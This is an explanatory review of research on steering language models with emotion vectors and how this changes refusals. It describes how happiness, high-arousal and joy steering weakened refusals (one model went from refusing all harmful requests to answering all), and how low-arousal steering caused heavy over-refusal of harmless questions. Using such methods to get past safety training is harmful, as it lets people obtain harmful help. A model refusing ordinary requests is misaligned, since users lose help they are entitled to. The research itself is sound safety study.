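# How happiness, anger and fear steering change language models' refusals of harmful requests

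## Emotion vectors, refusals and how both are measured

Companies train large language models to refuse some requests, such as a request for help with building a weapon. Activation steering can change how often a model refuses. A researcher adds a vector, which is a list of numbers, to the model's internal state while it runs, without changing the prompt or the model's parameters. Researchers compute emotion vectors from joyful, angry or fearful text, and adding one makes the model's writing express more of that emotion. The effect on refusals is less predictable. In a 2023 experiment, adding a happiness vector took one model from refusing every harmful request to answering every one. Later results are more mixed, and in some of them adding a joy vector increases refusals.

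### Activation steering

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector. The vectors pass through a series of layers. Llama 3.1-8B, a small Meta model used in many of these experiments, has 32. Each layer computes a correction and adds it to the vectors, so a vector that at first represents little more than a word's meaning gradually comes to reflect the words around it. The numbers the model computes along the way are its activations, and the running total is the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, and repeats the process.

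Steering inserts one more addition. If h is the activation at some layer and v is the steering vector, the steered activation is

h′ = h + αv

where α, the steering strength, is a multiplier that the researcher chooses. Take a toy residual stream of two numbers, h = (2, 1), with v = (0.6, −0.8) and α = 2. The steered activation is (2 + 1.2, 1 − 1.6), or (3.2, −0.6). Suppose now that the later layers make a refusal likely whenever the second number is above zero. The original activation leads to a refusal and the steered one does not. A strength of −2 gives (0.8, 2.6) and makes the refusal more secure. Llama 3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers per token, and no single one of them governs refusal so neatly, but the arithmetic is the same.

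Steering strengths are hard to compare between studies because the same number may change a model's activations by quite different amounts. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues, 2025) divides the steering vector by its length before multiplying it by the strength, while *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the vector without rescaling it first. With the vector (3, 4), whose length is 5, a strength of 2 therefore moves the activation by 2 units in the first study and 10 in the second. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) expresses strength relative to the average size of the residual stream. Studies also differ in whether they steer every layer or only a few, and the changes accumulate when every layer is steered.

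### How an emotion vector is made

Researchers usually compute an emotion vector by running many texts that express or evoke the emotion through the model, averaging the activations, and subtracting the average for a set of comparison texts. The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets have in common. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) surveys more than 130 papers and describes a general two-step procedure of identifying how a model represents a concept and then using that representation to steer the model.

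The choice of comparison text determines what the vector contains. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, used GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments that carry labels for 27 emotions or for none, and subtracted the average for the neutral comments. Diallo and colleagues used the same collection, grouped into six basic emotions plus neutral, but subtracted the average of all the other categories. An invented example shows the difference. Let the first of two activations rise with emotional text of any kind and the second with anger in particular:

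- angry text averages (3, 2)
- neutral text averages (1, 0)
- text expressing other emotions averages (3, 0.5)

Subtracting neutral from anger gives (2, 2), while subtracting the other emotions from anger gives (0, 1.5). Both results are called an "anger vector", but the first coordinate of (2, 2) is general emotionality, which a joy vector made the same way would share. If joy and anger vectors made from a neutral baseline have similar effects on refusals, this shared part is one possible reason.

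Accidental differences between the two sets also get into the vector. If the angry comments contain more swearing or politics than the other set, the anger vector will partly represent swearing or politics. One of the collections that Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested guards against this by pairing each neutral sentence with an emotional rewrite of it, which keeps the topic the same. Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic had the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. They subtracted the average across emotions, then cleared each vector of the main directions along which activations vary in emotionally neutral text. Sample size is also a problem. Diallo and colleagues had 19,440 comments for joy and 814 for fear, so their fear vector is based on much less evidence.

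The same care applies to the refusal direction, a vector that separates requests a model refuses from requests it answers. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) contrasts harmful prompts with harmless ones, which mixes refusal with harmful subject matter. *ALTSTEER* (2026) instead contrasts harmful prompts the model refused with harmful prompts it answered.

Steering with an emotion vector can change a model's behaviour, but this does not show that the model feels anything. The vector represents the concept of an emotion, which need not apply to the model. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude messages from a user who had taken Tylenol and felt wonderful. When they raised the dose in the messages from safe to life-threatening, activity along the "terrified" vector rose, although neither the user nor the model had expressed fear. They call the influence of such representations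 on behaviour "functional emotions" and state that this does not imply subjective experience.

### Valence and arousal

Psychologists often describe an emotional state by its valence (how pleasant or unpleasant it is) and its arousal (how activated or calm it is). Russell's *A Circumplex Model of Affect* (1980) set out the standard version of this scheme, which places emotions around a circle, with pleasure at 0 degrees and high arousal at 90. Russell asked 36 students to sort 28 emotion words into eight categories and computed each word's position from the results. "Happy" was at 7.8 degrees, "sad" at 207.5 and "calm" at 316.2. "Angry" and "afraid" were both in the unpleasant, high-arousal quarter of the circle.

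*NRC VAD Lexicon v2* (Mohammad, 2025) scores about 55,000 English words and phrases for valence, arousal and dominance on scales from −1 to 1, using ratings from roughly eight people for each. Raters were instructed to judge arousal separately from sentiment, with "murderer" as an example of a negative, active word and "negligent" as an example of a negative, inactive one.

Sun and colleagues asked Llama 3.1-8B to rate emotion words on the same kind of scale and averaged its ratings over three phrasings of the question.

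| Emotion | Valence | Arousal | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | 0.90 | 0.87 | pleasant, activated |
| Anger | −0.67 | 0.87 | unpleasant, activated |
| Fear | −0.70 | 0.80 | unpleasant, activated |
| Sadness | −0.80 | −0.60 | unpleasant, subdued |
| Relief | 0.67 | 0.00 | pleasant, neither activated nor calm |

Joy and anger have the same arousal but opposite valence, so comparing their vectors helps separate the effects of arousal and valence on refusals. If only arousal affected refusals, the two vectors should have similar effects. If only valence affected them, the vectors should have opposite effects.

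Two features of these ratings complicate that test. First, the model's score for joy puts it at about 44 degrees on Russell's circle, close to where the students put "excited" (48.6 degrees) and some way from "happy", which they placed near the middle of the arousal scale. A "happiness" vector may therefore carry a lot of arousal or very little, depending on the texts used to build it. Second, anger and fear have almost the same position on the circle. They differ clearly on Mohammad's third scale, dominance, which runs from being in control to being controlled, but most steering work leaves it out.

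Valence and arousal appear in models' internal representations. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the main axis of variation among their 171 emotion vectors correlated with human ratings of valence (0.81), and the second with arousal (0.66). Together the two axes accounted for 41% of the variation. The rest reflects other differences between emotions, which steering with a whole emotion vector also adds.

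### Training and testing refusals

Late in training, developers teach language models to refuse harmful requests. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) names the two main methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of replies, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the language model to write replies that the second model rates highly. Direct preference optimization drops the second model and trains the language model on the compared pairs themselves. Both methods teach the model to favour a refusal over a harmful answer, and both do so by changing the same parameters the model uses for everything else. A company may also place separate filters around a model, but the experiments here test the model alone.

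Researchers test steered models on harmful requests, which a model should refuse, and on harmless requests that sound harmful, such as how to kill a Python process (a running computer program). AdvBench and HarmBench are two widely used collections of harmful requests. XSTest and OKTest supply harmless ones, and refusing one of these is called an over-refusal. Without the harmless requests, a vector that made the model refuse everything would seem to improve safety. Before any steering, Llama 3.1-8B refused 86.5% of the HarmBench requests that Sun and colleagues gave it, along with about 20% of the harmless questions from OKTest and 8% of those from XSTest.

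Researchers then need a way to identify which replies are refusals. Searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry" takes little compute, but it misclassifies replies that contain an apology followed by the requested help. Most recent studies use a second model to judge the replies. Sun and colleagues used WildGuard, which the Allen Institute for AI trained to detect refusals and harmful content in replies. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) uses a general-purpose model to judge whether each reply is a refusal and whether it is coherent.

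The second question matters because a reply that doesn't refuse may still be useless. The following invented counts describe 100 replies to harmful requests, before and after steering.

| Reply | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 90 | 40 |
| The harmful help requested | 8 | 25 |
| Vague, evasive or off the subject | 2 | 10 |
| Broken text | 0 | 25 |

In the invented case, the refusal rate fell by 50 percentage points, but harmful compliance rose by only 17, because most of the lost refusals became nonsense or padding. A study that reported only the refusal rate could lead readers to think that harmful compliance had risen just as much. Some of the field's terms make this mistake easier. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), for example, defines "attack success rate" as the share of replies that bypass refusal, which would be 60% in the invented case. *EmoRSS* (2026) reports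 refusals and harmful compliance separately. Its method for reducing over-refusal of emotionally worded requests lowered refusals of harmless ones by 0.52 percentage points on Llama 3.1-8B and by 4.17 on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and the models answered no more harmful requests than before.

Models often produce broken text at high steering strengths, because a large enough push moves the activations outside the range that the later layers were trained on. Banayeeanzade and colleagues measured this trade-off on Llama 3.1-8B. With one set of vectors, raising the strength from 0.55 to 0.80 on their scale increased the share of open-ended replies with the intended emotion from 73% to 92%, but lowered fluency from 4.5 to 2.4 out of 5. They count results like the one at 0.80 as failures of the method and keep only settings with a fluency score of at least 4.

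In Sun and colleagues' refusal experiments, under 2% of Llama's replies were broken at steering strengths up to 0.20. At 0.45, the highest strength they report, 29% to 71% of replies were broken with steering along the arousal axis, and 84% to 94% with steering toward negative valence. With this many broken replies, the refusal rate is a poor measure of how much harmful help the model gave. Wehner and colleagues list low impact on a model's capabilities among the advantages of steering, but this can be true only at moderate strengths.

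Automatic scores of text quality only approximate human ratings. Diallo and colleagues compared them with more than 7,000 ratings from 190 people and found an average correlation of 0.78, though individual correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.99.

Even a change in coherent replies might have nothing to do with emotion, since any large enough disturbance could disrupt trained behavior. A random-direction control tests for this by using a random vector in place of the emotion vector. Sun and colleagues ran nine such controls on Llama, and refusal rates stayed within 2 to 3% of the unsteered baseline. Three of the nine directions lay in the plane defined by the valence and arousal axes. Their lack of effect is surprising because any direction in that plane is a mixture of the two. The other six make it unlikely that disturbance alone explains the results on this model, but they don't show whether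 a vector for a meaningful, unemotional concept would change refusal rates as much.

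## The view that a good mood makes a model compliant

The happiness result appeared in *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023), a long paper that also covers honesty, bias and memorisation, and gives emotion less than two pages. The researchers wanted to explain why Microsoft's Bing chatbot had seemed neurotic and passive-aggressive when it first came out. They tested LLaMA-2-Chat-13B, an open-weight model that Meta had trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback to refuse harmful instructions.

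### Making the happiness vector

Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 write more than 1,200 short scenarios, each meant to evoke one of the psychologist Paul Ekman's six emotions: happiness, sadness, anger, fear, surprise or disgust. The scenarios avoid words that would give the emotion away. In a happy one, a street musician plays your favourite song, and in an angry one, a parked car blocks your driveway. When the researchers ran the scenarios through the model they were studying, its activations gradually separated into six clusters from the early layers to the later ones. Scenarios that mix two emotions, such as clearing out a workspace before retirement, formed their own clusters.

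To compute a vector for an emotion, the researchers put each scenario in a prompt that asked the model to consider, for example, the happiness in it. In their standard method, they recorded the activation at the last token, paired the scenarios, subtracted one activation in each pair from the other, and rescaled the differences to a common length. They then used principal component analysis to find the line along which these differences varied most. This line, the first principal component, was the emotion's vector.

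A small example shows why they did not simply average the differences. Suppose that activations have two numbers, that the first rises with happiness, and that four pairs give these differences:

- (0.8, 0.6)
- (−0.8, 0.6)
- (0.8, −0.6)
- (−0.8, −0.6)

The average is (0, 0), because the happier scenario comes first in half the pairs and second in the other half. But the first number varies more than the second, so the first principal component is (1, 0). Since (1, 0) and (−1, 0) lie on the same line, the analysis cannot distinguish them. The method uses labels to choose the one that points toward happiness.

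The method therefore works even when the pairs are random, as they are by default. But it finds whatever varies most, which may not be happiness. Discussing their question-answering experiments, Zou and colleagues warn that a small random sample sometimes contains a superficial feature, which the first component captures instead.

The paper does not state whether the emotion vectors were made by pairing happy scenarios with scenarios for other emotions or with neutral text. It does specify a neutral expression as the contrast in a side experiment on CLIP, a model that handles images. The choice matters because happiness is the only clearly pleasant emotion of the six, so a contrast with the other five would mostly separate pleasant situations from unpleasant ones.

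The researchers then added each vector to the model's activations at the layers where it had identified the emotion well. They write that this raised the model's "arousal levels" in the chosen emotion, meaning how strongly the emotion was present, not arousal in Russell's sense.

### From no compliance to full compliance

LLaMA-2-Chat-13B complied with none of 500 harmful AdvBench instructions without steering, none with the sadness vector, and all 500 with the happiness vector. Sampling error cannot explain a difference this large. When an event never happens in 500 independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its true rate is about 3/500, or 0.6%. It is uncertain why the happiness vector had this effect and how much harmful help the replies contained.

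Zou and colleagues print three example replies to a request for help with killing someone. One is an ordinary refusal. Another is gushing, full of capital letters and delight at the question, but the excerpt breaks off where instructions would begin, so it does not show whether any usable help followed. The third apologises, begs the user not to leave and ignores the request. If the sadness vector produced many replies like this, the 0% for sadness would partly reflect distraction instead of refusal.

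Zou and colleagues do not explain in the paper or its appendices how they decided that a reply complied. If they searched for refusal phrases, they would have counted any cheerful reply as compliance, however vague. A judge looking for harmful help might have found a compliance rate well below 100%. The paper also gives no steering strength for this experiment and no measure of how coherent the replies were.

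Other experiments in the same paper are better documented. One on harmfulness tested Vicuna-13B, another open-weight chat model, on equal numbers of harmful and harmless instructions. Some of the harmful ones ended in an adversarial suffix, a string of near-nonsense that makes a model comply. Adding a harmfulness vector raised refusals of the instructions with suffixes from 16% to 81% and lowered the share of harmless instructions that the model followed from 98% to 92%. The emotion experiment included no harmless instructions, so its results don't show what else the happiness vector changed.

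### The comparison with people

Zou and colleagues explain the result by analogy with people, who "comply more in a positive mood than a negative mood". They cite Schwarz and Clore (1983), Milberg and Clark (1988) and Cunningham (1979) on how mood influences judgement and compliance. They argue that a model that learns to imitate human text more accurately may inevitably take on human psychological tendencies, including undesirable ones. They do not claim that the model has emotions, but they say it can track its own emotional responses, and they warn that people could use emotional manipulation to get around a model's safety training.

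The human evidence is weaker than this summary suggests. W. W. Norton's *Compliance*, a section of a social psychology textbook, lists the influence of mood on compliance among its learning objectives. But some of the classic studies relied on the weather to change people's moods, and later work has often failed to find the expected effects.

Schwarz and Clore found that people reported being more satisfied with their lives on sunny days than on rainy ones. Lucas and Lawless (2014), cited by the research methods blog Data Colada, analyzed data from one million Americans and found no effect of weather on life satisfaction. Cunningham linked sunshine to generous tipping among 130 customers on 13 spring days, according to Improbable Research's *Waiters' tips and the weather* (2013). Flynn and Greenberg later examined two years of sales data from a busy restaurant and found no significant relationship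 between sunshine and tips.

A small gift does not reliably make people more helpful either. FORRT's *Further Studies on the Effect of Feeling Good on Helping*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists one attempt to repeat a related experiment. In that attempt (Weyant and Clark, 1976), people who had found a dime were no more likely to mail an apparently lost letter than people who had not.

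These failures mainly concern whether sunshine or a dime is enough to change how people behave, so people who are already in a good mood may still be more likely to say yes. But the favours in these studies were small and harmless, and nobody has shown that a good mood makes people agree to help with a killing when they would otherwise refuse. Some psychologists have suggested that happy people avoid tasks that might spoil their mood, although Manucia and colleagues (1984) judged this a fairly minor influence on helping. On that view, a cheerful person might be less willing to discuss violence, even if they were more willing to post a letter. The research on people therefore supports no clear prediction about harmful requests, and certainly not a jump from 0% to 100%.

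The argument about imitation could still hold if moods had little influence on people's real decisions. A language model learns from what people write, so cheerful speakers would only need to agree to things more often than other speakers do in its training text. The model could learn that pattern from novels, advertisements and customer-service transcripts. A vector that makes the model write like a cheerful speaker might then also make it more likely to agree. This account is plausible, but the 2023 experiment did not test it. A test would need to measure how often cheerful speakers in the training text agree to requests, and whether models trained on text without that pattern still respond to happiness steering.

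### Other explanations for the same numbers

Zou and colleagues describe a correlation between the model's moods and its compliance, but only the happiness vector changed compliance. The unsteered model already complied with none of the harmful requests, so the 0% under sadness doesn't show whether sadness made the model more cautious. A model that refuses most harmful requests but not all of them, as Llama 3.1-8B does, would have allowed a fairer test. The happiness vector raised compliance to 100%, but weaker steering might have done the same, so that figure doesn't show the size of the effect.

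Happiness also tends to be a higher-arousal state than sadness, so comparing the two changes both valence and arousal. The paper doesn't report compliance for anger or fear, although its researchers had scenarios for both. The following table shows what two simple hypotheses predict.

| Vector | If pleasantness raises compliance | If activation raises compliance | Compliance in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
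| Happiness | Rises | Rises | 100% |
| Sadness | Does not rise | Does not rise | 0% |
| Anger | Does not rise | Rises | Not reported |
| Fear | Does not rise | Rises | Not reported |

The two rows with results fit both hypotheses equally well. An anger vector that left compliance at 0% would have supported the good-mood account, while one that raised compliance would have been strong evidence against it. A vector for contentment, which is pleasant but not activated, would have been just as useful, but contentment was not one of the six emotions.

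The experiment also lacks a random-direction control. Zou and colleagues ran one elsewhere in the paper, when testing whether steering could stop a LLaMA-2 model from reciting famous quotations. The unsteered model completed 89.3% of the quotations exactly. Adding random vectors lowered this only to 85.4% and 87.4% in two runs, while subtracting two versions of a memorisation vector lowered it to 47.6% and 37.9%. This comparison makes it much more plausible that the memorisation vectors contained something relevant to memory.

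Random directions had little effect on Llama 3.1-8B when Sun and colleagues tested them, so a random vector probably would not have produced 100% compliance in the 2023 experiment either. But that experiment used a different model, and without knowing its steering strength, it is hard to know how large a random vector would make a fair comparison.

Even if the vector's content caused the change, that content may not be a mood. Zou and colleagues extracted the vector by prompting the model to consider the happiness in a scenario, which is a judgement about a situation. They used nearly the same wording to extract "utility", meaning how good or bad an outcome is for someone. If the happiness vector represents this kind of judgement, adding it while the model reads a harmful request could make the model represent the request as pleasant. The model would then comply because it had misjudged the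 request, and the cheerful tone would be a side effect.

The harmfulness experiment suggests a way to test the misjudgement explanation. On Vicuna-13B, a harmfulness vector distinguished harmful instructions from harmless ones with more than 90% accuracy, even when jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past refusals) often made the model comply, so Vicuna was following instructions that its activations still marked as harmful. Researchers could measure the same signal in a model under happiness steering. If the signal stayed strong, the misjudgement explanation would be much less plausible, whereas a weaker signal would make it a serious alternative to the good-mood account. Zou and colleagues do not report this measurement.

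They also set out standards for this kind of evidence, which the emotion experiment only partly meets. Showing that activations vary with a concept establishes a correlation, and adding the vector tests whether it changes behaviour. To show that a representation is necessary, they recommend removing it and measuring what the model can no longer do. They report no such test for happiness and refusals. The result shows that adding enough of the happiness vector can override refusals in this model, but not that anything like mood normally affects whether the model refuses.

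### Later tests of happiness steering

The 2023 experiment used one model. A later blog post, vgel.me's *Representation Engineering Mistral-7B an Acid Trip*, informally demonstrated the effect on a second, Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from the French company Mistral. The happiness vector came from paired prompts telling the model to act extremely happy or extremely sad. With the vector added, the model gave an elated answer to a dangerous request it had previously refused. The post gives only this one example and no refusal counts. The original refusal also came after an explicit instruction to refuse unsafe requests, and the post notes that Mistral had less safety training than GPT-4.

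Banayeeanzade and colleagues provide stronger evidence. They steered Llama 3.1-8B toward joy and tested it on TrustLLM, a benchmark that includes harmful requests rewritten to get past refusals. The steered model refused less often, complied with more jailbreaks and more often gave help that a user could act on. It was also much more vulnerable to jailbreaks than the model steered toward anger, which is some evidence that the particular emotion matters.

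Banayeeanzade and colleagues found the same weakness when they made the model joyful with a prompt rather than a steering vector. This is the best support so far for the idea that joyfulness itself weakens refusals, because a prompt does not alter activations artificially, as steering does. But the instruction to be joyful may also act as an instruction to please the user. They attribute the joyful model's vulnerability to its strong tendency to cooperate, which could come from the emotion or from the role the prompt describes.

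Their example replies show that a cheerful answer may reveal little. Asked where to find protected species for poaching, the unsteered and angry models refused. The joyful model answered with great excitement, but it named only countries and regions where gorillas and sea turtles live, which any encyclopedia would provide. When asked about counterfeit identities, the joyful model declined and offered the user a hug, while the unsteered model opened with an offer to help.

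Banayeeanzade and colleagues also warn that automatic graders struggle with strongly emotional text. In a test of stereotypes, a model steered toward joy called a claim about crime in Berlin a misconception but talked at length about the celebrations after the fall of the Wall, and the grader marked the reply wrong. If a grader similarly missed a refusal in excited text, the results would exaggerate how much joy weakens refusals.

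No published study appears to have repeated the 2023 test on a later model with the same scenarios, extraction method and instructions. In the closest study, Banayeeanzade and colleagues found an effect in the same direction, but they built the vector from different texts and tested it on different requests. By contrast, Sun and colleagues found that joy vectors made from Reddit comments raised refusals.

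## The view that arousal matters more than pleasantness

Joy is both pleasant and high in arousal, so when steering a model toward joy changes how often it refuses, we can't tell which quality is responsible. In April 2026, Sun and colleagues published a way to separate the two. They found one direction in Llama 3.1-8B's activations for valence (pleasantness) and another, perpendicular to it, for arousal. Steering toward high arousal made the model refuse less, and steering toward low arousal made it refuse more. Steering along the valence direction had weaker and less regular effects.

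### Finding the two axes

Sun and colleagues began with the emotion vectors they had made from GoEmotions comments with a single label. They had one vector for each of the 27 emotion labels at every layer.

An invented example, with four emotions and activations of only two numbers, shows what they did next.

| Emotion | Emotion vector | After centring | Valence rating | Arousal rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
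| Joy | (5, 2) | (2, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Anger | (1, 2) | (−2, 1) | −1 | 1 |
| Contentment | (5, 0) | (2, −1) | 1 | −1 |
| Sadness | (1, 0) | (−2, −1) | −1 | −1 |

Mean-centring subtracted the average of all the emotion vectors, here (3, 1), from each one. This removed whatever the emotions have in common, including any general emotionality that comes from using a neutral baseline. The axes therefore capture how emotions differ, and they can affect refusals differently from single-emotion vectors, which keep the shared part.

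Principal component analysis then finds the directions along which the centred vectors vary most. In the example, these are (1, 0), along which the emotions lie 2 units on either side of the centre, and (0, 1), along which they lie 1 unit on either side. Llama's vectors have many more entries, and this step reduces each vector to a short list of positions along the main directions.

The last step, ridge regression, predicts the ratings from these positions. For valence, it chooses the weights β that minimise

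‖Zβ − y‖² + λ‖β‖²

where Z contains each emotion's position on the components and y contains the valence ratings minus their average. The first term is the prediction error. The second penalises large weights, which makes the regression less likely to fit accidents in a set of only 27 emotions. With almost no penalty, the weights in the example are 0.5 and 0 for valence, and 0 and 1 for arousal. The valence axis is then (1, 0) and the arousal axis (0, 1). For the real axes, the researchers used Llama's own ratings of the 27 emotion words, scaled each axis to a length of 1 and removed any overlap between the two.

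In Llama, the first principal component alone had a correlation of up to 0.89 with the valence ratings, while no single component exceeded 0.54 for arousal. Combining several components in a regression raised the correlations to 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal. These higher figures overstate the relationship because they were calculated on the same emotions used to fit the regression. With ten components and no penalty, a regression would reach a correlation of about 0.6 on average even if the 27 ratings were random.

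### Refusals under arousal steering

The following table gives Llama's refusal rate on HarmBench when Sun and colleagues steered along the arousal axis at every layer.

| Steering strength | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| −0.45 | about 94% |
| −0.30 | 93.5% |
| −0.10 | 90.0% |
| 0 | 86.5% |
| 0.10 | 82.5% |
| 0.30 | 59.5% |
| 0.45 | about 5% |

The refusal rate falls with each increase in steering strength, but not proportionally. The first 0.10 of strength lowers it by 4 percentage points, and the last 0.15 lowers it by more than 50. Weak steering probably changes the outcome only for requests the model was already close to answering.

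Lowering arousal increased refusals of harmless requests much more than refusals of harmful ones. At −0.45, refusals of harmless requests rose from 20% to 86% on OKTest and from 8% to 86% on XSTest. Refusals of harmful requests on HarmBench rose by only about 7 points, partly because they were already high. The calm model refused harmless requests almost as often as harmful ones, which would make it of little use as an assistant. Arousal seems to change how readily the model refuses any request, and there is no sign that it improves the model's judgement of what is harmful.

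Random directions changed refusal rates by no more than 2 to 3 points, even when they lay in the same plane as the two axes. One possible reason is that steering adds up across layers. If the arousal axis points in much the same direction at every layer, 32 pushes of 0.45 could total as much as 14.4. Pushes in unrelated random directions would mostly cancel and total about 2.5 (0.45 times the square root of 32). Sun and colleagues do not specify whether they drew a new random direction at each layer. If they did, the random controls disturbed the model much less than the arousal axis did and are weaker evidence than they appear.

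The arousal axis is distinct from the refusal direction. The researchers computed a refusal direction by contrasting harmful and harmless requests, and the valence-arousal plane is nearly perpendicular to it, at 86.5 degrees. Steering away from refusal also had a much stronger effect than steering arousal. At a strength of 0.30, it left a refusal rate of 2%, compared with about 59% for arousal.

### How much of the fall is broken text

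The 5% refusal rate comes from a steering strength at which 29% to 71% of replies were broken, so between 29% and 71% were coherent. Even if every remaining refusal was coherent, at least 24% of all replies were coherent and did not refuse, compared with at most 13.5% before steering. High arousal therefore weakened refusals, but the increase in coherent replies that don't refuse could be anywhere from about 10 to 60 percentage points.

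Sun and colleagues report only refusals, so harmful compliance may have risen less than that. Llama almost stopped refusing at this strength, but it may not have answered 95% of the harmful requests.

The 59.5% refusal rate at 0.30 is better evidence. In separate tests of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, the researchers treated strengths up to 0.30 as safe from significant amounts of broken text. The likely opening words of Llama's replies had also shifted at 0.30, and they think this shift is how steering changes refusals. But their firm figure for broken text in the refusal tests, under 2%, covers only strengths up to 0.20. Within that range, the largest fall in refusals they report for HarmBench is 4 points, at 0.10. The case for a large effect in mostly coherent text therefore depends heavily on the result at 0.30.

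### How valence compares

Steering toward unpleasantness at a strength of 0.30 raised refusals of XSTest's harmless questions from 8% to 55%, and steering toward pleasantness lowered them to 2%. This agrees with the good-mood account for harmless questions.

On HarmBench, moderate steering toward unpleasantness raised refusals to as much as 94%, but at a strength of 0.45 they fell to 30%. Sun and colleagues suggest that extreme valence steering also raises arousal, which would lower refusals. Broken text is a simpler explanation, because 84% to 94% of replies were broken at that strength. The 30% figure is weak evidence of how valence affects refusals, since at most 16% of replies were coherent and the judge must therefore have counted broken text as a refusal in at least 14% of all replies.

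Moderate unpleasantness thus raised HarmBench refusals about as much as low arousal did. The claim that arousal matters more rests on evidence that its effect is steadier across strengths and that it can lower refusals further. Both findings depend on comparing the two axes at equal steering strengths, which may not be fair. In the invented example, a push of 1 unit covers half the distance from the centre to joy along the valence axis, but the whole distance along the arousal axis. Llama's emotion vectors also vary most along a direction close to valence, so the same push probably departs further from normal along the arousal axis. A better comparison would scale each push to the natural spread of emotions along its axis.

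Whether arousal or pleasantness matters more also depends on the behaviour. Pleasantness mattered more for sycophancy, at least on one set of political questions. The model's sycophancy rate on these questions was 78% before steering. At a strength of 0.30, steering toward low arousal reduced it to 61%, and steering toward unpleasantness reduced it to 47%.

### The cost to other abilities

Sun and colleagues tested whether arousal steering made Llama worse at mathematics, using the 500 problems of MATH-500, and at following instructions, using the IFEval benchmark.

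| Arousal strength | Instruction following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| −0.20 | 61.2% | 38.6% |
| −0.10 | 62.1% | 38.8% |
| 0 | 62.7% | 39.2% |
| 0.10 | 62.3% | 38.4% |
| 0.20 | 60.9% | 37.8% |

The largest loss in mathematics, from 39.2% to 37.8%, is seven problems out of 500. A score near 39% on a test of that size has a margin of error of about 4 points either way, so the results are consistent with no loss. However, the unsteered score is the highest of the ten, which suggests a small real loss. The researchers report no scores at steering strengths of 0.30 or 0.45, where refusals fell most, so these tests don't show whether a model with greatly weakened refusals would still be good at mathematics.

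### What the arousal axis represents

The evidence that the arousal axis represents arousal is weaker than the evidence that the valence axis represents valence. Sun and colleagues ran 44,728 English words through Llama and compared each word's position on the axes with human ratings from Mohammad's lexicon. The best correlation was 0.71 for valence and 0.23 for arousal, so position on the arousal axis accounted for only about 5% of the variation in human arousal ratings. They argue that arousal depends on context, which single words lack. They also refitted both axes using human ratings of the emotion words instead of Llama's. The new valence axis pointed in nearly the same direction as the old one at every layer, but they don't report this comparison for arousal.

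Steering the model while it wrote about everyday scenes gave a mixed result. A separate model scored the writing for valence and arousal on scales from 1 to 5. At the highest strength, steering toward high arousal raised the arousal score by 0.50, but steering toward low arousal lowered it by only 0.16. Steering toward pleasantness raised the arousal score by 0.49, almost as much as steering toward high arousal did.

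These scores don't match the refusal results. If refusals depended on how activated the model's writing is, pleasantness should lower them about as much as high arousal, and low arousal should do very little. Instead, pleasantness had a weaker effect, and low arousal raised refusals of harmless questions by 66 to 78 points. The scorer may miss some kinds of calm in writing. The arousal axis may also contain something else, such as hesitancy or reluctance to engage, that affects refusals more directly.

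Emotional prompts raise the same doubt. The researchers placed 15 short statements of bad news before a mixture of harmful and harmless requests. All 15 raised refusals, by as much as 30 points. They also all moved Llama's activations toward unpleasantness and low arousal, even though they included news of a house fire and a missing sister, which would cause high arousal in most people.

*EmoRSS* (2026) tested the effect of adding statements of distress, which are unpleasant and high in arousal, before otherwise unchanged requests. The share of harmless requests that received no useful answer rose from 18.23% to 21.35% on Llama 3.1-8B and from 5.73% to 22.92% on Qwen3-8B, whereas it should have fallen if high arousal always lowered refusals. The test included 128 harmless requests, so the Llama increase is only a handful of replies, but the Qwen increase is large. Some of these replies comforted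 the user and ignored the question, so they were not refusals in the ordinary sense. Compliance with harmful requests was already zero on both models and stayed close to it, so the test could not show whether distress makes those requests less likely to succeed.

Kuznetsov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) found in *FreakOut-LLM* that stressful background text slightly raised harmful compliance across ten models, while relaxing text had no detectable effect. This is closer to what the arousal view predicts, but stress is both unpleasant and high in arousal, so separating the two would require testing pleasant excitement. Distressed wording may also affect a model differently from a steering vector, because the model can respond to what it infers about the user from the words.

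### Steering through a sparse autoencoder

A second study from April 2026, *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* (Sun, Li and colleagues), ranks the dimensions differently. It introduced E-STEER, a method for steering valence, arousal and dominance separately. Most of the experiments used Qwen3-8B. The lead researcher, Moran Sun, is not the Sun who led the work on the two axes.

E-STEER uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained on a language model's activations. Its encoder converts an activation into a list of features, nearly all of which are zero for any given text, and its decoder reconstructs the activation from those features. Because so few features are active at once, each is often easier to interpret than a single number in the original activation. For example, one feature might be active mainly in angry text.

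To find features for an emotional dimension, Moran Sun and colleagues gave the model pairs of prompts with the same task but opposite emotional labels. They selected the 50 features whose activity differed most and kept those that differed consistently across pairs. These features respond to an emotional label in the prompt and may not be the ones that make the model's own writing emotional.

E-STEER increases or decreases the chosen features, and the decoder converts that change into a vector. The method then rescales the vector in proportion to the length of the activation and adds it at layer 17. Settings range from −10 to 10, with 0 as neutral. The printed formula appears to contain an error, because the sign of the setting enters both when the features change and when the vector is rescaled. The two minus signs would cancel, so a setting of −3 would have the same effect as +3. The reported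 results differ between negative and positive settings, so the code presumably handles the sign correctly.

The safety experiment used HarmBench requests and measured the probability of risky output, which included biased and hallucinated content as well as harmful content. Compared with the neutral setting, risk fell by

- 52.7% at a valence of −3
- 21.7% at an arousal of −3
- 68.3% on average at a dominance of +6

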